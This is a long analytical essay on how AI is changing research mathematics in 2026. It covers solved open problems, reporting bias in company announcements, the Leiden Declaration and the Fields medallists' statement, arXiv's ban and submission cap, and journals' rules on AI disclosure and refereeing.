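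Epoch AI requires each open problem on its *FrontierMath* page to come with a program that can check a proposed solution, even though nobody knows one yet. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A program can compare all the rows in moments. The rule makes the collection easy and fair to use as a test, but it excludes every problem whose solution an expert would have to check.

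Jobs and money could then shift toward the problems AI is used on. Karthik Ganapathy, who co-wrote the Declaration, says in UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics* that technology companies offer researchers stimulating work at a time when universities are short of money and academic jobs are insecure.

Tao explains the danger with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Mathematicians who solved a hard problem usually developed new techniques along the way, trained students in them and eventually wrote textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable proxy for overall progress. A company that optimizes for solved problems can raise this number without producing new techniques, trained students or textbooks.

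### What happened to the Erdős problems

The Erdős problems became a test bed for AI partly because they were convenient. The mathematician Jared Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that once Thomas Bloom had collected them on his website, AI companies realised they could use the list as a benchmark. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas.

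The need to check proofs narrowed the choice of problems further. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested its best agent on only the 353 open problems that were available in formal logic, and the agent solved nine. Bloom's website listed 652 open problems in early August, so the team probably passed over nearly half of the open problems because they had no formal statement.

The Leiden Declaration predicted that incentives would draw researchers towards problems that suit AI. Some people did move towards such problems. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, says AI has made him much more productive, and other contributors now invite him to collaborate. But Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point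 anymore," he told Quanta. If other experts react as Alon did, they will leave the areas where AI works best, and the people who remain will be less able to judge its output.

### The 100 most-discussed open problems

Many Erdős problems are minor, so they can't show whether AI neglects important questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months before the count appeared in early December, 32 of the top 100 were solved, either by AI systems or by people with a great deal of help from them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

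djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that breaks a general claim, so a system can often find one by searching and then check it easily. A proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the suspicion finds no support.

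OpenAI's October release of 372 results supports this pattern. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among them (21%). 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives only about 50, but that count came from searching the abstracts for words such as "disproof" and would have missed some. It also reports that the results cover 17 areas of mathematics, far more than the Erdős problems do. Some of the results are probably also in djbinder's count, so the two figures are probably not independent.

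AI may do better on famous problems. According to Leech and colleagues, the release includes apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. Even if these included all 500 on the list, the model apparently solved at least 18% of the listed problems it tried, compared with about 8% or less of the others. OpenAI may have used more computing power on problems that would attract attention, or well-known problems may be easier for a model because mathematicians have written more about them. The list is weak evidence of importance, since language models produced it by comparing problems in pairs.

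### What the counts leave out

A ranking by mentions measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which depends on the size of the field. A question that matters to all 50 specialists in a small field will get fewer mentions than one that interests 500 of the 5,000 in a large field. An obscure field could lose all its young researchers without affecting djbinder's figures. The ranking also favours old problems with names.

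The count of solved problems leaves out theory-building for another reason. Much of the value of such work lies in finding the right concepts, and a list of open problems has no entry for a concept that nobody has thought of. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. A mathematician who spends five years on a new theory may add nothing to the number of solved problems, even if the theory later makes a dozen of them easy to solve.

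Detecting neglect of some areas would require comparing the topics of papers, grants and jobs before and after AI became useful. The evidence so far is thin. *Q* (2026), a note on whether AI has accelerated discovery, reports that arXiv submissions in some areas doubled in less than a year, but growth in one area doesn't show that people abandoned another. The note also reports that the value of the additional papers is hard to measure.

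The evidence on jobs is mainly individual cases. Jacob Tsimerman announced on the day he received the Fields Medal in July that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. Alon says that several first-rate mathematicians have moved to AI companies, partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is".

Companies have also begun to fund particular kinds of research. Anthropic and OpenAI offered $2 million in AI credits for the Caltech Mathathon, an event planned for 30 October at which participants would prompt language models to solve open problems. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects that AI companies treat mathematics as "an advertising opportunity" and leave the unpaid work of checking to others. According to a headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, early adopters of AI and its critics had found common ground over the event by 22 October.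 OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. These could help people understand the results but would also draw mathematicians' time towards problems the company chose.

### Successes without failures

Tao writes that public evidence on what AI can do in mathematics suffers from "severe reporting bias", because people announce successes and not failures.

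OpenAI's ten results from August are an example. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison read this as under $2,000 per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent as much on without finding a solution. On either reading, the figure covers only the successes. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, but outsiders could not check this.

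On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems", but it had not yet released the proofs. The advisory group, known as AGMAI, is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine members, including Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. According to AGMAI's page of the same title, OpenAI had asked some of the members about an external advisory board, and they chose to form an independent, unpaid group instead.

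AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release AI-generated mathematical results and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it recommends that companies publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also recommends that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and state how many comparable problems its models failed to solve.

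A week later, OpenAI released its 372 results and this time gave the number of attempts, which was about 4,000 according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Readers can therefore take the failures into account when they judge the results.

According to the company, 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, are full solutions. That is about 6% of the 4,000 problems, or 9% if partial results also count. Someone who saw only the release might think that the model usually solves a problem completely.

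The computing time per result also changes when failed attempts are counted. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt also took three hours, the whole project used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution. The failures may have taken more or less time, since OpenAI's average covers only the results.

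Other tests that report their failures also have low success rates.

| Test in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Erdős problems, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | Quanta Magazine |
| Google DeepMind's agent on formalized Erdős problems, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Quanta Magazine |
| All AI systems on Epoch AI's open problems, around August | 50 | 3 | 6% | Understanding AI |
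| GPT-6 Astra on *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | 2 | 3% | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| OpenAI's internal model, October | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% | Leech and colleagues |

The rates don't show a trend, because the lists differ in difficulty and the systems had different budgets. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. An easier set of problems could explain the difference. First Proof avoids this uncertainty because its organisers choose the problems before anyone knows which ones AI can solve.

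The successes are impressive even at a low rate, since solving 6% of the open problems attempted would be extraordinary for a mathematician. But the rate matters to a graduate student deciding whether to rely on a model for a particular lemma, or to a funder judging whether a field still needs people.

OpenAI's October release included prompts for only ten of the results. The most celebrated result, which shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from the company's standard procedure, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to the resources it required.

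Prompts matter because writing them can take a good deal of human skill. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on an Erdős problem if they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to write prompts that presented the problem as easier than it was. Price then gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until one looked workable. The headline "GPT-5.2 solved the problem" would leave out this work, and someone who typed in the bare question might get a much worse answer.

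### Who can use the strongest models

The unit-distance result and OpenAI's August and October releases came from models that outside mathematicians could not use at the time. They could read the proofs but couldn't try the same models on their own problems or measure how often the models failed. A doctoral student could also be working on a conjecture that a company had already put on its list of problems.

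AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI replied in its October announcement that it was working to release the model responsibly, and that it needed to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists. It therefore accepted much of AGMAI's advice on how to publish results, but not the request to stop producing them with internal models.

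Public models have also let people contribute to mathematics who previously could not. Bloom was surprised that, before the unit-distance result, most of the AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. Price left college before finishing and says he can't verify the solutions himself, but in May he and Barreto were co-authors, with Tao and others, on a paper that resolved Problem 1196.

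Access is most unequal for the hardest problems. Most researchers could afford the few dollars that GPT-6 Astra cost per First Proof problem, but not the millions that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. The Declaration also aims to protect mathematicians who refuse to use commercial models for ethical reasons, but their alternatives are weaker. In First Proof's October round, the system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of the problems, although the system's software may partly explain this.

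Gowers doubts much of the Declaration's argument about incentives, but agrees that mathematicians should certainly worry about colleagues who lack good models. He sees no hope that the present system of hiring, funding and recognition will stay as it is, and isn't sure that it deserves protection.

### Can companies decide what is interesting?

Gowers is less worried about the autonomy of mathematics. He argues that if a company produced a lot of research that mathematicians found dull, its money could not change their minds. They would say what the AI could and couldn't do, and the company would feel challenged to do what it couldn't.

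The reaction to the October release supports part of this, since Tim Santens and Roman Sauer found the results interesting without OpenAI having to persuade them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of first responses on a mathematics blog, Santens wrote that the zeta function result had seemed like "complete science fiction". Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the "deeply creative" solutions to two otherwise completely different problems.

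A postdoctoral researcher whose contract is about to end may find a company's questions shallow and still take a job there. Enough of these decisions would change what mathematicians work on, even if they all still agreed about which problems were deep.

Gowers also considers hype a smaller problem than some of the others, since plenty of people publicly correct it. Critics do correct exaggerated importance, as Bloom quickly did when GPT-5 was claimed to have solved ten Erdős problems. But they can't correct a missing failure rate, because only the company knows it. In August, they could only point out that OpenAI hadn't given one. Mathematicians did have some power here, which they used by organising AGMAI and making specific demands.

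### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a statement on the "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, writes that the statement grew out of a week of discussions and was too urgent for the kind of consultation behind the Leiden Declaration. By 18 September it had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), far more than the Declaration had gathered since June.

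The Leiden Declaration expressed the fear that companies would favour problems of little depth, whereas 25 Fields medallists object in a joint statement to how companies use deep ones. According to the summary in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a famous open problem serves as a landmark because solving it has usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. When companies use these problems as benchmarks, they may obtain answers faster than anyone can absorb the ideas. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

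They also argue that a supervisor gives a student a problem largely so that the student will learn to do research by struggling with it. If an AI system solves the problem first, the student loses that exercise, even if the proof is correct, well written and fully cited. None of the Declaration's rules on disclosure and attribution would prevent this.

In a post three days before the statement, Tao (2026) compared good open problems to drinking water, which can be scarce even beside an ocean. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding an extremely distant digit of pi, but problems that are neither too easy nor hopeless, and that teach something when solved, are much rarer. He thinks companies are using these up "in a non-renewable fashion".

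The comparison understates how often a solution leads to new questions. Within weeks of the unit-distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, on sums and products. The version for whole numbers remains open. But they first had to study the unit-distance proof, and they had time because there was only one. When 372 results appear in a day, most will wait much longer to be read, so Tao's worry is more convincing about speed than about the supply of problems.

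The objection also applies to individuals who use AI. The Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) quotes the mathematician Sang-il Oum, who criticises people for running a model on many problems at once and publishing the few that it solves. He fears that this will cut off the subject's new growth. The practice also combines both kinds of bias, because the problems that appear in print are the ones the model could solve, and readers never learn how many it failed on.

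Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that standards of understanding have changed before, as when mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. He thinks communities could learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way. Google DeepMind has an interest in this conclusion, but the precedent is real. However, the mathematicians who proved the classification spent decades on it and trained one another as they went.

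Tao's signature attracted particular attention because he had been publicly optimistic about AI and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that on 9 September Tao looked back on "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings. He wrote that the situation had become much worse, and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

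Tao's account of mathematics changed less than his opinion of the AI companies. In the August essay, he had already applied Goodhart's law to problem-solving and warned that the industry's financial incentives favor achievements that are easy to quote. But he expected mathematicians to emerge "stronger and more resilient" once they had made their goals explicit. The September statement puts more of the responsibility on the companies.

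Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's response to the statement led to the creation of AGMAI. Other mathematicians organised in opposition. The Association for Human Mathematics launched in the same week as the statement, although its founders had begun work before the Navier–Stokes news. In October, it condemned OpenAI's release of the 372 results, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

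The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange identities. The comparison is a fair reply to the literal sentence, since mathematicians have never needed permission to prove a theorem, but it doesn't address the medallists' complaint about what happens to a subject when answers arrive much faster than people can learn from them. Aaronson thinks that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, and that human understanding should remain central to mathematics.

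## Rules adopted by journals, archives and mathematical societies

The volunteers who screen preprints and referee papers are the first to deal with a surge in AI-assisted mathematics. Archives, publishers and societies have rules on AI, but most predate the Leiden Declaration. A London Mathematical Society policy from November 2025 is the closest match to the declaration's recommendation on disclosure, and is stricter in places.

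### The load on moderators and referees

arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, a monthly record. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets, as Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), or roughly one for every four or five submissions. The September total took eight years to double, from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, and then only two years to double again. Annual growth therefore rose from about 10% to about 40%. The Chinese journalist 闻乐 (2026) adds that arXiv's category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in those two years, while the others roughly doubled. Mathematics has lately grown faster than that, since Contaldi's count more than doubled in a single year.

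arXiv's moderators check that a submission is properly prepared and likely to interest researchers, but they don't referee it. According to CERN Courier (2026), rejection rates have climbed, and the number of submissions held back for a closer look has climbed faster. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the magazine that these cases put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers.

Preprint counts don't measure journal submissions, and the evidence on submissions is mostly testimony. Editors at the Leiden workshop in 2025 complained of a flood of AI-assisted papers claiming to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In an editorial in the International Mathematical Union's *IMU News 137* (2026), Christoph Sorger writes that the burden on referees "may increase substantially" if AI makes it easier to produce long, polished and technically impressive texts. This is more cautious than the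 Declaration, which describes the pressure on reviewing as already increasing. Sorger adds that the union's Committee on Publishing followed the Declaration's development closely.

Even a modest increase in submissions can cause long delays. If a journal's referees can handle 100 papers a month and authors start sending 120, the backlog grows by 20 a month. After a year, a new submission waits behind 240 others, more than two months' work, and the wait keeps getting longer. Editors can shorten the queue by rejecting more papers without asking a referee, but they would then have to rely on quick signals such as the author's reputation. That would hurt the newcomers whom the Declaration asks mathematicians to welcome.

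### arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI text

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it, as 404 Media reported the next day. The Declaration came out nineteen days after the announcement, so arXiv wasn't acting on it. The rules behind the penalty are older. Since January 2023, arXiv has required authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and has not let them list it as an author. It also holds each author responsible for the whole paper.

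In a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026), Dietterich reasons that if authors clearly didn't check what a model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Sigurðsson's examples of sufficient evidence are references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to insert the actual experimental figures. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. After the year is up, arXiv may ask the author to submit only peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

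All co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share the blame. A mathematician who never used the model could therefore be barred from posting preprints for a year because a collaborator pasted in an invented reference. That is a heavy penalty for a postdoctoral researcher applying for jobs, and a good reason to check the bibliography of a joint paper.

The penalty targets obvious carelessness and would miss most of the errors that First Proof's referees found. ChatGPT's flawed proof about invariant measures, for example, contained a subtle mistake that a human author could also have made. Citing a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain is an error that is equally hard to attribute to a model. Zhao and colleagues estimate that even invented references mostly got past arXiv's moderators. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026)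 reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. Sigurðsson says detection tools are available, but staff have to test each one and build it into arXiv's system, and by then authors may have changed their habits or moved to newer models.

### The cap on submissions

On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice now is. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. Revised versions don't, although after the fifth version an author can post only one a week. arXiv's limit of three active submissions at a time, in place since 2024, still applies.

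闻乐 reports that arXiv complained of "thin" papers with little content and of "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several. The cap of two papers a month gives authors a reason not to split their work. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, and five co-authors could post ten papers a month.

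The cap had little visible effect in its first month. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), about 4% more than in September. The total might have been higher without the cap. Much of the growth may also come from people who used to write one paper a year and now write three, whom the cap doesn't affect.

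The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. Avasthi argues that work sped up by AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The objection is weaker in mathematics, where few people could write three good papers a month even with AI, and colleagues also have to read them.

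However, a strict cap may push mass-produced results towards the informal channels that the Declaration wants mathematicians to resist, because a company can put any number of manuscripts on its own website. Under the cap, one person would need fifteen and a half years to post on arXiv the 372 results that OpenAI released in early October.

### What authors have to disclose

The Leiden Declaration notes in its preamble that the IMU's Committee on Publishing, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics had already produced related material.

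The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a February 2023 statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct. The society, which publishes some of the most selective journals in mathematics, had adopted the statement by May 2024. Authors must disclose, in the "Materials and Methods" or a similar section, AI that they used to write the manuscript, produce images, or collect and analyse data. This wording suits laboratory science better than mathematics. A mathematician who gets the proof of a lemma from a model and writes it up unaided has not used AI for any of these tasks, so the statement, read literally, would not require disclosure.

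In November 2025, the London Mathematical Society adopted a rule that authors must declare every use of AI, whether it suggested an idea, did a calculation, found or checked a proof, or only polished the English. They must name the tool and describe what it contributed, and the journal can ask for more detail. They must also declare ordinary mathematical software if it did a substantial part of the work. Under this rule, de Dios Pont and colleagues would have had to report that the strategy for their lemma came from GPT-5.4, even though they wrote the correct proof themselves.

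| | Leiden Declaration | arXiv | American Mathematical Society | London Mathematical Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | Author rules January 2023; ban May 2026; cap October 2026 | COPE statement of February 2023, adopted by May 2024 | AI November 2025; computer-aided proofs November 2024 |
| What authors disclose | All automated tools, in a separate section | Significant use of generative AI | AI used for writing, images or data | Any use of AI, including for ideas and proofs; other software if its role was substantial |
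| AI as an author | No | No | No | No |
| Errors and citations | Only the human authors are responsible | Every author is responsible for the whole paper | Authors are fully responsible | Authors are fully responsible and must check for plagiarism |
| AI use by referees | Follow the publisher's rules and explain any use | Doesn't apply, as arXiv has no referees | Not in the AI statement | Only to polish a finished report |
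| Formal proofs | Supply them where feasible and appropriate | Not in the AI rules | Not in the AI statement | Separate policy on computer-aided proofs |
| Sanctions | None | One-year ban for unchecked AI output | Authors are liable for ethical breaches | Editor and society decide whether the AI use was permissible |

All four agree that AI can't be an author. COPE explains that a program can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement.

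The London policy's guidance on drafts also goes further than the Declaration's. It tells authors to read an AI service's terms, looking for words such as "data reuse" and "opt out", and to confirm that the provider doesn't claim ownership of their content or limit its use. These checks would show an author whether a service could train on an unpublished proof, a possibility that worried Buckmaster after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

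The London policy's attribution rule may be too strict. It requires authors to cite any work on which the AI's output depends, but they often can't find out from the model what that work is. The Declaration lets authors say in the paper that they couldn't attribute an idea satisfactorily. The London policy has no such provision, so an honest author who suspects a missing source has to keep searching or drop the argument.

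Cambridge University Press' *AI Policy for Content Creators* covers everything the publisher prints, including mathematics journals such as *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*. Its plagiarism rule applies to other people's ideas as well as their words, so it would cover a case like Stephen Miller's complaint about OpenAI's sphere-packing proof. Another clause says authors should not use AI to generate images "or other content" unless the tool clearly has the necessary copyright permissions for its training and output. The companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret, so no mathematician could establish that a tool has these permissions. Taken literally, the clause rules out nearly all AI-written text. Cambridge probably had pictures in mind, since another clause makes authors accountable for "any use of AI" in their work, which implies that some use is allowed.

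PRIMUS (2025), a journal about teaching undergraduate mathematics, said in August 2025 that it was open to responsible use of language models. When authors submit a paper, its publisher, Taylor & Francis, has them tick a box to confirm that they have read its AI policy and will comply with it. The box gives readers no information, but it makes concealing AI use riskier. An author who leaves out a disclosure section can claim to have forgotten it, but one who ticks the box and hides the use of AI has made a false statement to the journal.

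A journal could retract a paper for undisclosed AI use. Nair, writing for Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers, reports that COPE changed its retraction guidelines in August 2025 to include "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" among the grounds for withdrawing a published article. The guidelines are advice to editors, so retraction is not automatic. But all of the London Mathematical Society's journals are COPE members and subscribe to its principles (London Mathematical Society, 2025), so their editors would have good grounds for following the advice. They would first have to discover the AI use, which is difficult when AI supplied an idea and a person wrote the text.

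### Whether referees may use AI

Referees face tighter rules than authors. The London Mathematical Society treats it as misconduct to upload a manuscript under review to an AI tool "in any format". Its referees may use AI to improve the wording of a report they have already written, if they give the tool only their own text and tell the editor. Editors face the same restrictions. Cambridge is slightly more flexible and allows people to put manuscripts into generative AI tools if the owner of the intellectual property explicitly agrees and the material stays confidential. The Declaration defers to the publisher's rule.

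Banning referees from giving submissions to AI models makes sense when the work is confidential. It also stops referees from submitting a model's opinion as their own, which editors have reason to fear because AI judges tend to mark proofs more generously than experts do. But most mathematics papers are on arXiv before a journal receives them, so the ban at London Mathematical Society journals mostly covers papers that anyone else can download and give to the same model.

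The ban also keeps referees from using tools that could save them time, such as the AI proof checker that Liu helped develop. An author can run such a checker before submission and include the results, but a referee who doubts a step can't run it again. Referees can still compile a Lean file, because that doesn't involve a language model, and authors can still supply a formal proof. The London Mathematical Society supports the publication of computer-aided proofs, and its guidance from November 2024 explains what authors should submit and how the journals will review it.

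If journals keep the ban while submissions grow, they will need either more referees or more help from authors. A reasonable compromise would be to let referees use AI on manuscripts that are already public, provided they tell the editor and check any error the AI reports before including it in their review.

### Endorsements and a refusal

According to Scientific American, the participants at Leiden modelled the Leiden Declaration on earlier documents about open science and data management. Such statements depend on institutions to adopt them. *Nature* endorsed the declaration in June. Leiden University's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* quotes the journal's editors, who were impressed that both sceptics and optimists about AI had signed and wanted other fields to join the discussion. By November, the declaration's news page listed support from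 the IMU, the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, the Rényi Institute, and the national mathematical societies of Mexico, Turkey and Norway.

The same news page separately lists organisations that announced the Declaration but did not necessarily endorse it, including the London Mathematical Society. In its notice of 2 June, the society describes the recommendations neutrally and links to its own AI policy, but does not say whether it agrees with the Declaration.

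The IMU's leadership endorsed the Declaration. In an editorial, Sorger singles out two dangers: the unequal relationship between mathematicians and companies, and the chance that some areas will become fashionable only because AI works well in them. The editorial is more pragmatic about industry than the Declaration. Sorger writes that it would be unrealistic to expect every useful partnership to fully meet academic standards of openness.

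The General Assembly of the International Mathematical Union (IMU) met in New York on 20 and 21 July, with 157 delegates from 66 countries. None of the fifteen items in *Resolutions of the IMU General Assembly 2026* (2026) is about AI, so the delegates adopted no resolution on the Declaration. The items deal with matters such as membership fees, a new medal and contact between mathematicians in periods of political tension. The delegates elected Ulrike Tillmann, who wrote the union's statement of support on the Declaration's website, as president from January 2027.

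AI was much more prominent at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia a few days later. Tao presented the Declaration in a public lecture on 24 July, and Portegies presented it on 26 July in a panel on publishing that also included a talk on fraudulent papers. The International Mathematical Union's *IMU News 138* (2026) calls AI one of the strongest themes of the congress. In the same issue, two members of the union's committee for women in mathematics disclose at the end of their article that they used AI for language editing and proofreading.

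On 5 August, the executive committee of the European Mathematical Society announced that it would not endorse the Declaration. It gave three reasons. Mathematicians disagree about the text, as did the committee itself; the role of AI is changing quickly; and the discussion should pay more attention to the opportunities AI may create. The committee called the Declaration "a valuable contribution" all the same and did not criticise any particular recommendation. (The Edinburgh Mathematical Society, which has the same initials, welcomed the Declaration as timely and important.)

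The complaint about balance is fair, because the Declaration mentions enthusiasm for AI in its opening paragraph and then lists five threats and no benefits. The other two reasons, rapid change and disagreement, are weaker. Rapid change is a reason to revise rules often, and the working group dated its text to May 2026 for that or a similar purpose. The IMU endorsed the text while stating openly that some colleagues would object to parts of it.

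The Declaration recommends that professional bodies prepare to become involved "if major mathematical results are claimed using unconventional means". The European society refused to endorse the Declaration, but did become involved in September with its statement on the Navier–Stokes proof. Endorsement commits an organisation to nothing specific. The Fields Institute's autumn panels tried to turn the recommendations into practice, taking two or three at each session. All the author rules in the table predate the Declaration, and the arXiv cap, which came later, was not among its recommendations.

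### What OpenAI undertook in October

Journal policies don't apply to companies unless they submit papers. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and described a new way of releasing them. One result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus. It implies that the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, holds in every dimension. The model had found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. The other two results were in computer science and physics.

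OpenAI wrote that the manuscripts were best understood as "a form of raw research data". To help turn them into scientific understanding, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study the new results. These experts recommended three different release strategies. OpenAI had previously asked outside mathematicians to check the unit-distance proof, but this time it let experts influence the release.

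OpenAI's approach addresses part of the Fields medallists' complaint that answers arrive faster than people can absorb them, but it is modest. The company called it an experiment for this release, so it could do something else next time. The shepherds also come in only after the company has chosen and solved the problems. The announcement came eight days after the discovery, which isn't long for a group of specialists to understand a proof of a conjecture from 1991.

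Calling the manuscripts raw data is an honest way to warn readers that nobody has yet turned the proofs into proper papers. But a company could also use the label to excuse missing citations and poor explanations, and leave other people to fix them. Scientists who share data are expected to say how they produced it, and the Declaration refers authors to the FAIR principles, which were written for data. By that standard, OpenAI would be expected to give readers the prompts, failed attempts and computing time for each manuscript, much as AGMAI had recommended.

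In November, OpenAI made two further offers to researchers. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* extends free use of ChatGPT to as many as 200,000 of them and promises not to train on their data by default. That would suit a mathematician with an unpublished proof better than a personal account, where users have to opt out of training. Free access also reduces the disadvantage of researchers who can't pay, although it makes them more dependent on one company, and OpenAI can still withhold its strongest models. A day earlier, *Our new blog for science* had invited scientists to publish results, methods and accounts of their experiences on OpenAI's website. The Declaration allows blog posts that support a published paper. Such posts would conflict with it only if mathematicians came to rely on them to find out what is true.

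### Are journals worth defending?

Gowers thinks the Declaration defends journals more than they deserve, since mathematics already spreads through arXiv and a journal adds little except prestige. On this view, insisting on peer-reviewed outlets would use referees' time for little more than prestige, just when AI is making referees even scarcer. Bachman makes a similar but broader criticism, that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values.

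Recent cases give Gowers some support. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, and nobody waited for a journal to settle the question. Nine specialists had written a companion to the unit-distance paper before the public heard about it. The Declaration mentions "community scrutiny" alongside peer review, which allows for checks that no journal organises.

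But arXiv relies on journals more than Gowers suggests. To decide whether to trust an author again after a ban, it asks for papers that have passed peer review. It may also require acceptance by a journal before hearing an appeal against a moderator's decision. In 2025, its computer science section began requiring peer review for survey articles and position papers. If journals disappeared, arXiv would have to find another way to make these judgments, and its moderators are already overloaded.

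Community scrutiny also goes mainly to famous results, which is why dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof. But an editor can ask a specialist to read a paper that nobody would otherwise choose to read, and can refuse to publish it until the author fixes the gaps and adds the missing citations. First Proof's referees found errors in proofs they had been assigned to read.

The case for journals is stronger for the ordinary results that AI now produces in bulk than for those that make headlines. Lean can do much of the checking where a formal proof exists, but someone still has to judge novelty and credit. Gowers may well be right that this work doesn't have to happen at a journal. The Harvard summit's proposal for new kinds of outlet and the Palomar registry are early attempts at alternatives, but Palomar's founders don't offer it as a substitute for human review. Until another system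 assigns readers to minor papers, a journal referee may be the only person besides the author who reads the whole proof of a minor AI-assisted lemma.

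## Arguments over human authorship and credit

Journals and archives refuse to list AI systems as authors. The Leiden Declaration goes further and states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". It adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. This recommendation combines three claims: machines can't answer for errors, every AI result depends on human labour, and a human should get the credit for each theorem. The claims about errors and labour are largely right, but they don't establish the claim about credit.

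### Who answers for errors

When a published proof is wrong, readers expect its author to answer questions, repair the argument or withdraw the paper. Authors who make many mistakes lose their colleagues' trust. A model can sometimes find its own error when asked, but it has no career to lose, and its developer may have replaced it by the time anyone notices the error.

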